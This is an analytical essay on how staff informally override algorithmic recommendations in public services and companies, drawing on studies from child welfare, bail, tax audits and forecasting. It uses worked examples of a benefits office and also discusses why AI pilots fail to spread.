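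Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It includes following advice when better information contradicts it, and missing a problem because the system did not point it out. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This supports the idea that people check more when they are held responsible for errors, but it does not show what they would do in an office where they could also bypass the system.

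Public officials do not seem to defer to algorithms automatically. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm. In the second experiment, whose participants were not civil servants, people followed advice from either source more readily when it matched stereotypes about ethnic groups. The civil servants did not, and the researchers suggest that a recent national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits had made these officials more alert to discrimination.

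These experiments compared advice from software with advice from experts, so they cannot show how carefully anyone checked it. An official who approves everything unread, whatever the source, would show no automation bias by this measure. The participants also made one hypothetical decision, with no other cases waiting.

Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen later ran an experiment with Dutch police officers, reported in *"Just Like I Thought"* (2023). They found that officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and that adding explanations did not increase their trust. If caseworkers behave similarly, they will question a flag when it conflicts with what they already believe. Ruth has seen late wages before, so the cleaner's flag looks wrong to her. A new colleague in the same office might see nothing odd about it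 and approve it, even though nobody owns the output in either case.

### A hypothesis about when each response occurs

A user has to notice that a recommendation is wrong before deciding what to do about it. Missing ownership may make users less likely to look for errors, but more likely to bypass the official procedure once they find one.

Whether users mostly bypass recommendations or approve them unexamined may depend on how busy they are, how easily they can spot errors, and whether they face the consequences of wrong decisions, for instance because their name is on the letter. The studies above support parts of this hypothesis but do not test it as a whole.

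A small model shows how the three conditions could work together. Suppose Ruth cares only about her own time and can take one minute to look at a claim before following the flag. The look is worthwhile if:

q × v × b × 40 > w × 1

In this model, q is the chance that the flag is wrong, v is the chance that a one-minute look reveals the error, and b is the chance that she has to explain a wrong decision later. Explaining one takes her 40 minutes, as in the earlier model. The value of a minute now, w, is 1 on a quiet day and higher when there is a backlog of claims. For simplicity, the model leaves out the time she would spend on a call. All the numbers are invented.

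On a quiet day with q = 0.10, v = 0.9 and b = 1, the left side is 3.6 and the right side is 1, so Ruth looks. Any one of three changes would stop her:

- If the queue grows until a minute is worth five, the right side rises to 5.
- If the error is hard to see and v falls to 0.2, the left side falls to 0.8.
- If only a quarter of wrong decisions come back to her, the left side falls to 0.9.

The model also has a sharp threshold. On a quiet day when every wrong decision comes back to her, looking is worthwhile for a caseworker only if v, her chance of spotting an error, is above 0.25. A caseworker with a 24 percent chance would never look, while a colleague with a 26 percent chance always would. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026), a formal model of workers who choose how much to delegate and check, similarly finds that tiny differences in checking ability can produce very different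 behaviour. Some of these workers rationally check less than their employer would want. Their managers might attribute this to laziness or blind trust when it follows from the workers' incentives.

Now suppose Ruth has looked and doubts the flag. In the earlier model without an owner, a call was her quickest route. If wrong decisions never came back to her, following the flag would be quickest, because it would take no extra time, while the call would take 1 minute and the form 3. That would not be unexamined approval, because she had looked, but the cleaner would still have to wait for the money.

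The table sets out what the hypothesis predicts when a recommendation is wrong, nobody owns it, and users have a parallel channel.

| Workload | Errors easy to see? | Wrong decisions come back to the user? | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Yes | Yes | Informal override |
| Light | Yes | No | Acceptance despite doubts, unless the user cares about the person affected |
| Light | No | Yes | Unexamined approval, or a request for someone else to check |
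| Heavy | Yes | Yes | Informal override of glaring errors, unexamined approval of the rest |
| Any other combination | | | Unexamined approval |

The exception for users who care about the person affected could be important. Ruth knows what a six-week delay would mean for the cleaner, and the staff in Wisconsin who changed children's scores were often trying to get the child a suitable placement. Users like these may look for errors and bypass the system even when nobody would blame them. The hypothesis also assumes that accepting is easier than rejecting. Pop-up alerts are often easier to dismiss, so for them "unexamined approval" in the table would become unexamined dismissal.

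Chile's benefits institute fits the hypothesis poorly. The officials there who felt most accountable were the most willing to let algorithms automate decisions. If that willingness carried over into their daily work, making users face the consequences of wrong decisions could lead them to follow the system instead of checking it. The officials may have expected the algorithm to protect them from blame. In that case, b should measure how much blame users expect after following the system rather than how accountable they feel in general.

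### An experiment that would test it

A test would need a recommendation with no owner and an informal way round it, both of which the managers' experiment left out. Researchers could give experienced caseworkers closed benefit claims whose correct outcomes are known, so that no claimant would have to wait for money. A system would flag some of the claims, and the researchers would plant ten wrong flags among each caseworker's claims.

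The experiment would vary four things:

- **Owner.** Half the caseworkers would have a named official who replies to objections within the hour and can withdraw a flag. The other half would have the same form, but with no name on it and no reply.
- **Name on the decision.** Half would sign their decisions and later answer questions about the wrong ones. The others would send decisions in the office's name and hear nothing more.
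- **Workload.** Each caseworker would spend one day with 40 claims and another with 200, in random order.
- **Visibility.** Half the wrong flags would conflict with a payslip on the screen. The other half would require the caseworker to open a second file.

Every caseworker could also edit the data and ring a colleague who can close a case. The researchers would record the calls, the edits and the files each person opened, to distinguish unexamined approval from acceptance after a check. They would have to tell participants about the recording without drawing attention to the calls, since people who feel watched may behave more formally than usual.

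The crucial comparison is between the effect of removing the owner on caseworkers who sign their decisions and its effect on those who don't. If the hypothesis is right, when errors are easy to see and the workload is light, removing the owner will lead to many more informal overrides among those who sign, and few or no additional ones among those who don't. The same increase in both groups would mean that the user's name does not matter in the way hypothesised. No increase in either group would cast doubt on the ownership explanation itself.

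Such an experiment would have to be large. If removing the owner raised informal overrides from 20 to 30 percent of wrong flags, researchers would need about 290 independent decisions with an owner and 290 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. But decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. With ten wrong flags per caseworker and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions, they would need about 820 decisions from 82 caseworkers in each group, or 164 caseworkers altogether. Testing whether the effect differs by 10 points between signed and unsigned decisions would take about four times as many caseworkers, or roughly 660. Restricting the comparison to visible errors on quiet days would raise the number further.

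## Whether informal overrides make decisions better or worse

Informal overrides can correct errors that a system cannot detect, but they can also bring back the bias, inconsistency and favouritism that the system was supposed to reduce. Ruth's call to the investigator about the cleaner's claim corrects a mistake the system could not have avoided, because it has no data on which employers pay late. Another caseworker could make the same kind of call to help a friend, or to help only the claimants she finds sympathetic.

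A flag is a yes-or-no recommendation, so rejecting it helps only if it was wrong. If s is the share of rejected flags that were wrong, overrides improve the office's decisions on balance when:

s × (harm of following a wrong flag) > (1 − s) × (harm of rejecting a sound flag)

Rejecting flags improves decisions only if enough of the rejected flags are wrong. If delaying an honest claimant is as bad as paying a claim that needed investigation, more than half must be wrong. If the delay is three times as bad, more than a quarter must be. If a fifth of all flags are wrong, as in the earlier example, a caseworker who rejects them at random will make decisions worse on average in both cases.

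### Call workers who saw the wrong score

Some of the best evidence on overrides comes from the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to give each report a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home scores 18 or higher, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

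The county later discovered that database queries had returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used these errors, which would be unethical to create deliberately, to study how workers responded to wrong scores. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the ones on the workers' screens.

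Workers investigated 66 percent of the reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57 percent of the labelled reports where the correct score would not have triggered it. They therefore rejected wrong labels more often than labels in general, but still followed most of the wrong ones.

Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the others. The investigations seem to have been justified. More than half of the investigations into underestimated reports led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigations.

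These workers could look up the correct records themselves and had learned to make the decision before the tool existed, advantages that users elsewhere may lack. Most of the errors in the scores were also small. The recalculated score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a worker made the right decision.

### Racial disparities and a disputed dataset

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues used data from the same hotline to compare workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that would investigate every child the tool rated as high-risk. They concluded in 2022 that workers had reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children.

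County staff then told the researchers they had used the wrong data files, and sent them new ones. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation.

| | Original data | County's new data |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Black–white gap in investigation rates, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
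| Black–white gap in investigation rates, workers using the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, workers using the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding about race held up. The gap between Black and white children could be smaller partly because workers investigated fewer children than the rule would have, but it also narrowed in relative terms. On the new data, a Black child would have been 1.36 times as likely as a white child to be investigated under the rule, and was 1.16 times as likely when workers decided.

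However, workers were not much more even-handed than before the tool arrived, when the gap in the new data was 7.8 points, so they had mostly declined to adopt the tool's larger disparity. A smaller gap also does not prove that either set of decisions was fair, because nobody knows how many children in each group were in danger.

The finding about accuracy reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer believe their data can show whether the workers or the tool are more accurate. This is partly because an investigation can itself affect what later happens to the child, and because workers do not aim to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

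*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county, which avoided some of these problems. Teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score for a randomly selected group of reported families, and were free to disregard it. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21 percent lower among children in that group than in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

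The teams' discussion notes suggest that the tool led them to pay more attention to information it did not use, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. They did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that a rule based on the score alone would have done worse, but they could not test one for legal and practical reasons. Only 4 percent of the children in the sample were Black, so the trial adds little to the argument about race.

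The evidence from bail judges is less encouraging. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court if released, so Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods to deal with this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges chose no better than at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

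Bias may account for some of the bad overrides. In a study of sentencing cited in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status all predicted departures from the algorithm's advice. High-quality studies are scarce, according to the review.

### Car parts and demand forecasts

Companies can measure the value of an override more easily, because they find out what sold. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), a car parts retailer used software that flagged products for removal from its stores, but merchants could overrule it and keep a product. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the software in about 15 percent of its stores, chosen at random, and followed the merchants in the rest.

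The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent on average. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that a newer product has little sales history for the software to use, while a merchant may know why customers are starting to buy it. The average loss is less certain than the difference between growing and older products, since the loss was significant only at the 10 percent level in several of the researchers' checks.

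Forecasters show a similar mixture of knowledge and overconfidence. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts at four British-based companies, where staff adjusted an average of 75 percent of the forecasts their software produced. At three of the companies (a drug company, a food company and a maker of cleaning products), the adjustments cut the average percentage error by a modest 3.6 percentage points.

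Large adjustments tended to help, whereas small ones made little difference or did harm. Reductions helped much more than increases. In more than a third of the increases at these three companies, staff raised a forecast they should have lowered. If the companies had allowed only reductions, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, attribute the pattern to a general bias towards optimism.

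The fourth company, a retailer, had far worse results, with upward adjustments doubling the forecast error from 32 to 65 percent. These overrides looked like mistakes because the researchers judged them as predictions of demand, when staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is deliberately higher than the most likely demand. The staff had never defined what they meant by a forecast, however, so other managers could have misread their figures in the same way.

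*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reports a similar result from more recent data. Across about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products.

### Recent experiments in government

Three field experiments published in 2026 compare officials' judgement with an algorithm's. They test the effect of removing discretion, which is not quite the same as testing overrides, but they help show when staff know something useful.

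Officials in Dakar knew too little to value property accurately. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods to valuation by officials or by an algorithm, and checked 2,289 of the valuations against professional assessments. An algorithm that used property details entered by officials reduced the average error by 45 percent compared with officials' valuations. One that used only remotely collected data reduced it by 56 percent.

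The officials were also inconsistent and biased. When they valued properties at their own discretion, differences between individual officials explained 34 percent of the variation in errors, compared with 9 percent when an algorithm used data they had collected. In a separate exercise, officials valued the same photographed property 31 percent lower when they were told its owner was retired. Knebelmann and colleagues looked for signs of collusion between officials and owners and concluded that the main problem was ignorance.

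Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, describe an experiment in which tax inspectors chose half of Senegal's annual tax audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the rest. The algorithm's audits detected 47 percent less evasion and were 17 percentage points less likely to take place. An inspector who doesn't carry out an audit the algorithm chose may be overriding it informally, or may just be short of time.

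An environmental enforcement agency in Peru let an algorithm assign cases to some of its legal analysts, while managers kept assigning cases to the others. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) found that the algorithm reduced on-time completion by about 5 percentage points, from a base of around 40 percent. Managers had been matching complicated cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm ended that matching. Suggested completion dates, which analysts could ignore, raised on-time completion by about 4 points.

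Managers in Peru knew their analysts, and inspectors in Senegal knew their taxpayers, but property officials had no comparable knowledge of prices. This suggests that an override is most likely to help when the user has relevant information the system lacks. Ruth's knowledge of late-paying employers is information of this kind, though a vague feeling that a claimant seems honest probably isn't.

### What carries over to informal overrides

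These studies mostly measure overrides that were recorded, or that researchers could detect by comparing a surviving recommendation with the final decision. None counted overrides made by telephone or by altering inputs. Their averages could be a poor guide to Ruth's calls, because the overrides people hide may differ from those they leave visible.

There are reasons to expect hidden overrides to be worse than visible ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large adjustments work well because forecasters tend to make them only with good evidence, knowing that senior managers will notice if a big change goes wrong. Nobody reviews Ruth's overrides, so she can make one on a hunch. She also has no colleague to challenge her, unlike the social workers in the trial by Grimon and Mills, who discussed each family as a team and wrote notes.

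Without review, she also has a harder time improving. If a quality team told her that 15 of her last 20 rejections were right and that the other five all involved self-employed claimants, she could be more careful with the self-employed. After a call, she usually hears about a claim again only if something goes badly wrong.

But the objections that go through an official procedure are not necessarily the best ones. If the form is slow or managers punish people for using it, caseworkers may raise sound objections by telephone and use the form only when somebody is likely to ask about the decision. Review can also do little to improve decisions. At the Swiss banks, the credit officers' corrections had no detectable relation to defaults.

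In the few cases researchers have been able to examine, informal overrides appear to have improved some decisions and worsened others. At the European bank, loans defaulted more often when loan officers had re-entered customers' data. The child welfare staff in Wisconsin altered scores to get children suitable placements, but also sent some children to unnecessary therapy.

When most overrides are informal, reviewing the recorded ones reveals very little about how often overrides are right overall. In the earlier example, only 40 of the office's 200 monthly overrides were recorded. Suppose reviewers find that 30 of the 40 were right. The share of all overrides that were right could then be anywhere from 15 percent (30 of 200), if all 160 informal overrides were wrong, to 95 percent (190 of 200), if all 160 were right. Reviewing the recorded ones more carefully would not narrow that range.

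### How good overrides can make a system worse

Even if all of Ruth's decisions are right, they can do harm by corrupting the data the system learns from. Suppose the supplier retrains the system once a year on the office's records, and counts a flag as correct unless somebody recorded an override. The score for each type of claim is the percentage of its past flags that count as correct. Real models are more complicated, but they also depend on accurate records.

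Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a year in which wages jump for a single month. Of these, 300 have a real problem and 700 involve back pay. The system initially gives every such claim a score of 80, so it flags them all. The caseworkers recognise all 700 wrong flags and get every honest claimant paid on time.

In the first year, they use the official form to reject 60 of the wrong flags. In another 400 cases, they spread the back pay over the months it covers, as Ruth did, which removes the flag. In the remaining 240, they press "accept" and settle the matter by phone.

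The 400 edited claims no longer show a jump, so the supplier's data contain only 600 claims of this type. The 240 wrong flags that were accepted count as correct, along with the 300 flags that really were correct. The new score is therefore 540/600, or 90%, when the true figure is 30%.

Both routes contribute to the error. If the caseworkers had edited the same 400 claims but used the form for the other 300, the score would have been 300/600, or 50%, because editing removes accurate examples from the data. The telephone calls raised the score from 50% to 90% because they leave wrong flags recorded as right.

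In the second year, the flags keep coming and fewer caseworkers bother with the form.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a one-month jump in wages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flags that are really correct | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong flags rejected on the form | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong flags removed by editing the data | 400 | 500 |
| Wrong flags accepted on screen and settled by telephone | 240 | 180 |
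| Claims of this type left in the data | 600 | 500 |
| Flags the data show as correct | 540 | 480 |
| Score after retraining | 90 | 96 |

After two rounds of retraining, the system makes the same mistake with higher confidence, and the supplier can truthfully report that the office's records support 96 percent of these flags. The director might then let the system open investigations by itself, which would make 700 honest people a year wait six weeks for their money.

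If the caseworkers had recorded all 700 overrides in the first year, the score would have fallen to 30 and the flags would have stopped, letting the 300 real problems through. But the supplier could have learned from 700 forms mentioning back pay that the system lacked a field for the period each payment covers. Forms without reasons would have been much less useful. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69 percent of the companies in their survey claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

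The supplier could avoid some of the damage by keeping the original inputs, as the European bank's forgotten archive did, and by learning from the results of completed investigations instead of from clicks. It would still have no result for a file that an investigator closed as a favour.

The Allegheny fault is a partial real-life parallel. Workers often compensated for wrong scores, while the fault went undiscovered for some time. Their decisions were on record, so informality did not cause the delay, but the case shows that users can compensate for errors without exposing them. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool displayed only a score, and that workers might have spotted the fault if they had seen the inputs.

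Wrong inputs can also make a system look worse than it is. The Dakar algorithm that used property details fitted better than the one that used only remote data in tests with assessors' data, but it did worse in the field. Knebelmann and colleagues trace this to officials entering the wrong details, such as the type of cladding on a building. Although these were errors rather than overrides, an evaluator who saw only the poor valuations might have rejected a sound rule, and could do the same if staff had altered the details on purpose.

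### What the affected person loses

To contest a decision, a person needs to know the reason for it, but an informal override can leave a reason on file that is not the real one.

Suppose a claimant named Daniel scores 40, well below the threshold for a flag. A caseworker distrusts him because three adults with different surnames live at his address. The caseworker adds an estimated cash income to the claim without recording this suspicion, and the score rises to 74. Daniel receives a letter saying that the system selected his claim for investigation.

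If Daniel asks for an explanation, the office will describe how the system scores income. He may challenge the estimate, but he won't know to explain who lives with him, which might have taken him one sentence. A reviewer could find that the system calculated the score correctly from the data and dismiss his complaint. If the caseworker treats other shared households the same way, nobody comparing the files would see the pattern, because each contains a different invented income.

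An override in someone's favour can cause trouble too. The cleaner gets paid, but her file now shows wages spread over three months, while her payslip shows them all in March. If an auditor notices the mismatch next year, the office might accuse her of misreporting her income and demand the money back. She never saw the edit and has no document showing that a caseworker made it for a good reason. If the override had been recorded, she could point to Ruth's explanation.

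Informal overrides can also disadvantage other claimants. A second hospital cleaner, whose caseworker has never heard of the late-paying employer, waits the full six weeks. She could reasonably argue that the office should treat her like her colleague, but the record doesn't show that anyone rejected her colleague's flag.

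## Whether informal overrides keep systems from spreading beyond the pilot

Organisations often try a system at one site and never extend it, or extend it and find that little changes. Informal overrides could be part of the reason. A pilot usually has an enthusiast who answers questions and fixes errors, even if that is not officially their job. When the system goes into general use, the enthusiast returns to other work, but staff still doubt some of its recommendations, so they ask a colleague, change the inputs or ring somebody who can close the case. Each site develops its own habits.

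Managers can see that staff are logging in, but not whether they follow the recommendations. If the promised savings don't appear, nobody can explain why, and the organisation drops the system or leaves it running at a few sites.

In *Why insurance AI pilots stall after deployment* (Green, 2026), Rob Galbraith, who used to lead innovation in insurance, describes how a model can lose support after a pilot. Data scientists and business experts build a model together, the pilot goes well, and the project closes when the model goes live. The data scientists start another project and the experts return to their regular jobs. If the model then needs monitoring or an upgrade, Galbraith said, "you're kind of stuck". This is one practitioner's experience, and it concerns the loss of support more than what staff do afterwards.

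*How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), an opinion piece from the London School of Innovation, describes a similar risk. In a pilot, a senior person may read the outputs and deal with problems as they come up. That can be enough for a trial, but some organisations keep doing it after the system has become part of daily work.

### From one office to thirty

Suppose a region has 30 benefits offices and pilots the fraud-scoring system in Ruth's. The system flags 100 claims a week. Caseworkers doubt 40 of the flags and take them to Amir, an analyst who helped choose the system. He spends 15 minutes on each, or ten hours a week. Half of the doubted flags turn out to be wrong, and he helps the caseworkers record overrides for them.

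The other 29 offices then adopt the system, and the number of queries rises from 40 a week to 1,200. Answering them would take 300 hours a week, the work of seven and a half full-time employees, but the region has assigned nobody. If Amir gave up all his other work, he could answer 160 a week, or 13 percent of them.

Suppose Amir has moved to another project. Caseworkers use the form for 60 of the 1,200 doubtful flags. They press "accept" on another 600 and settle them by telephone, and they follow the remaining 540.

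| Each week | Pilot in one office | General use in 30 offices |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 100 | 3,000 |
| Queries | 40 | 1,200 |
| Hours needed to answer them | 10 | 300 |
| Hours available | 10 | 0 |
| Recorded overrides | 20 | 60 |
| Informal overrides | 0 | 600 |
| Agreement shown in the log | 80% | 98% |
| True agreement | 80% | 78% |

Offices would also come to handle flags differently. Caseworkers in one might know a helpful investigator, while those in another have nobody to ring and follow flags they doubt. How long claimants wait would then depend partly on where they live, though the logs from both offices would look much the same.

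The number of queries need not grow in proportion to the number of offices. Suppose 24 of the original 40 queries came from faults that affect every office, such as the misreading of back pay. Somebody with the authority to correct those faults could remove 720 of the 1,200 weekly queries by fixing each fault once. The other 480 would take 120 hours a week, the work of three full-time employees.

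Support teams vary widely in size relative to the number of users. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes a government AI lab with about eight full-time staff working on a product with 4,000 users. Another government assistant had a team of about ten for a pilot with 18,000 users. These teams also develop the software, so the figures don't show how much time they spend answering questions.

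The argument's last step, from bypassing to stalled adoption, is weak. A director who saw logged agreement rise from 80 to 98 percent would have little reason to stop the rollout. Bypassing would hold the system back only if the director noticed that the benefits were missing, and many other things can make benefits disappear or prevent a system from spreading.

### Why public bodies cancelled 61 systems

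In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand that public bodies had paused, cancelled or banned. They found them mostly by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents during 2020. They recorded every factor that contributed to each decision, so one system can count under several factors. The counts total 147, or about 2.4 per system.

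| Factor in the decision | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
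| Procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company's decision to withdraw the system | 3 | 5% |

The list has no category for staff who bypass a system. The "ownership" category doesn't cover this, because Redden and colleagues discuss it alongside procurement and private suppliers, and seem to mean control of the system itself. Bypassing could be counted in the largest category, since a system whose recommendations staff ignore is not doing what its designers intended. But even if bypassing contributed to all 31 decisions in that category, which is very unlikely, that would be only half the list. Public opposition and legal action appear far too often to be minor factors.

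Eighteen of the 61 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition. Staff could hardly have bypassed a system that a city banned before the police used it, although Redden and colleagues note that some forces may already have tried one. Of the other 43 systems, 3 ended during development, 9 after a pilot and 31 after implementation. Most of these 43 had got past the pilot, so the study is more useful for explaining why organisations withdraw systems than why pilots fail to spread.

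The search method also favours public failures. Journalists and campaigners are much more likely to notice a system that wrongly accuses thousands of people of fraud than one that caseworkers ignored until a manager let the licence expire. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, and it would be most likely to miss quiet failures of this kind.

### Obstacles in government

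The OECD finds that many government AI projects remain in early stages. In a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 public-sector uses of AI, 58 percent were planned, in development or in a pilot. By contrast, 70 percent of those in a database for Latin America and the Caribbean had been implemented. The OECD attributes this difference to the database's use of public information, which may leave out plans and pilots. Neither figure is a failure rate, because a project in its pilot this year may be in general use next year.

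Five obstacles appear across all areas of government: a lack of skills, poor or inaccessible data, too little practical guidance, aversion to risk, and difficulty showing results. Cost, outdated IT, and restrictive or unclear laws matter more in some areas than in others. In a survey of British officials by the software company SAS, 67 percent named cost and budgets as an obstacle, 63 percent a lack of skills, and 57 percent old IT systems.

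Cost is a serious alternative to the departing enthusiast as an explanation because it would produce the same pattern. Tax authorities told the OECD that small pilots are cheap and easy, but expenses can grow exponentially when an agency extends a system. A region that could afford the benefits system in one office might abandon it when extending it to 30, even if every caseworker followed every flag. Old IT in the other offices could also stop the system from spreading if the pilot office happened to have the newest computers.

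The OECD does not list a missing owner among the obstacles, though it might contribute to some of them. Only 8 percent of the British government's AI projects show measurable benefits, and only 16 percent show forecast costs. A parliamentary committee found "no systematic mechanism for bringing together learning from pilots". If Amir had been responsible for the system after the pilot, he could have measured its effects and passed on what he had learned about back pay, but he could not have replaced the region's old computers or changed the law on sharing data.

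The OECD does discuss staff resistance in the form of algorithm aversion, which it attributes partly to staff lacking skills and safe places to experiment. It recommends training, and says workers need a say in a system's inputs and room to use their judgement. Training might help a caseworker who distrusts every flag, but it would do little for Ruth, who already understands why the back-pay flags are wrong.

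### What company surveys measured

Surveys of companies often report that AI projects fail, but most do not measure whether staff follow recommendations. CIO Dive (2025) reported that 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17 percent a year earlier. The average organisation scrapped 46 percent of its proofs of concept before they reached production. The companies named cost, data privacy and security risks as the main obstacles.

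These figures come from the research firm S&P Global's survey of 1,006 mid-level and senior IT and business professionals in North America and Europe (*Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*, 2025). S&P Global (2025) states elsewhere that they answered in October and November 2024, so the much-quoted 2025 figure describes 2024. A high rate of scrapped proofs of concept isn't necessarily bad, since companies run them to find out which ideas are worth pursuing.

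A later round of the survey fits the enthusiast argument better. In *Agentic AI Use Cases*, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) describe many initiatives stuck in limited deployment, even though respondents saw most projects as delivering value. They also report that companies struggled to measure returns consistently. Projects that users like may fail to spread because nobody owns them, but they could equally be too expensive to extend.

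The best-known claim about failed pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report on generative AI by MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Of the organisations studied, 60 percent had evaluated tools built for a specific business task, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into production. The report describes this as a 95 percent failure rate.

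Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, points out that the 5 percent success rate counts the 80 percent of companies that never ran a pilot as failures. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. The figure also seems to rest on interviews with 52 organisations, so it represents two or three companies. If it was three, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 to 16 percent. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives thought it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a modestly useful tool would have counted as a failure.

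Wiblin also notes that the people who wrote the report were developing or selling the kind of AI agents it recommends. The report attributes most failures to tools that don't learn from feedback, a problem these agents are supposed to solve.

MIT NANDA asked executives and frontline users how often they met various barriers to extending a pilot. Resistance to adopting new tools ranked first and concerns about model quality second. "Resistance" might include employees who accept a recommendation on screen and then do something else. It would also include a department head who refuses to buy the tool, so the ranking does not show how much of the resistance was informal.

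The report has better numbers on personal AI tools. Fortune (2025) reported that only 40 percent of the companies had bought an official language model subscription, but workers at more than 90 percent said they regularly used personal tools for their jobs, often without IT approval. A company could count towards the 90 percent even if only a few of its workers used these tools. Most of this use, such as drafting emails, probably has nothing to do with overrides.

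One interview comes closer. A corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafts because the tool's summaries were rigid and she could guide the chatbot towards what she needed. Strictly, this was not an override either, because the tool summarised contracts and did not propose decisions.

More recent surveys suggest that adoption is stalling less often. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, 44 percent of respondents at organisations using AI said they were extending it across the enterprise. The figure was 38 percent in McKinsey's 2025 survey of 1,993 people (*AI at work but not at scale*). About one respondent in five said operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI.

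If losing an enthusiast were the main obstacle, large organisations should have more trouble extending pilots, because one person can help a smaller share of their staff. The evidence on size is mixed. In MIT NANDA's sample, companies with revenue above $100 million ran the most pilots but extended the smallest share of them. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 54 percent of organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion were extending AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of smaller ones. Both findings could be true, since a large company can abandon most of its pilots and still extend a few, and it can also afford a support team.

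These surveys mostly reflect the views of senior staff. Of the 1,490 people who told McKinsey in 2026 about their own use of AI at work, 72 percent were executives or senior managers and 13 percent were employees without a management role. A director answering for the benefits region would truthfully report that the system was in use at all 30 offices, but the answer would not include the 600 telephone calls a week.

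### Whether clear responsibility helps systems spread

Several surveys link clear responsibility for AI with better results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, based on 1,491 responses from July 2024, 28 percent of respondents at organisations using AI said the chief executive oversaw AI governance, and 17 percent named the board. On average, two leaders shared the job. Chief executive oversight was among the factors most strongly correlated with the effect on earnings that respondents attributed to generative AI.

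The question covered the policies, processes and technology for developing and using AI responsibly, but not who answers for a particular system's outputs. A chief executive who oversees AI governance may not own those outputs any more than the director of the benefits office does.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) compares about 500 organisations by whether they had clearly assigned responsibility for the safe and ethical use of AI. Those that had done so averaged 2.6 on a four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for the rest. The comparison is partly circular, because two of the scale's five dimensions concern governance. If all five count equally, a difference of two levels on each of those two would alone produce the whole gap. The scale also measures an organisation's practices, not how far its systems have spread.

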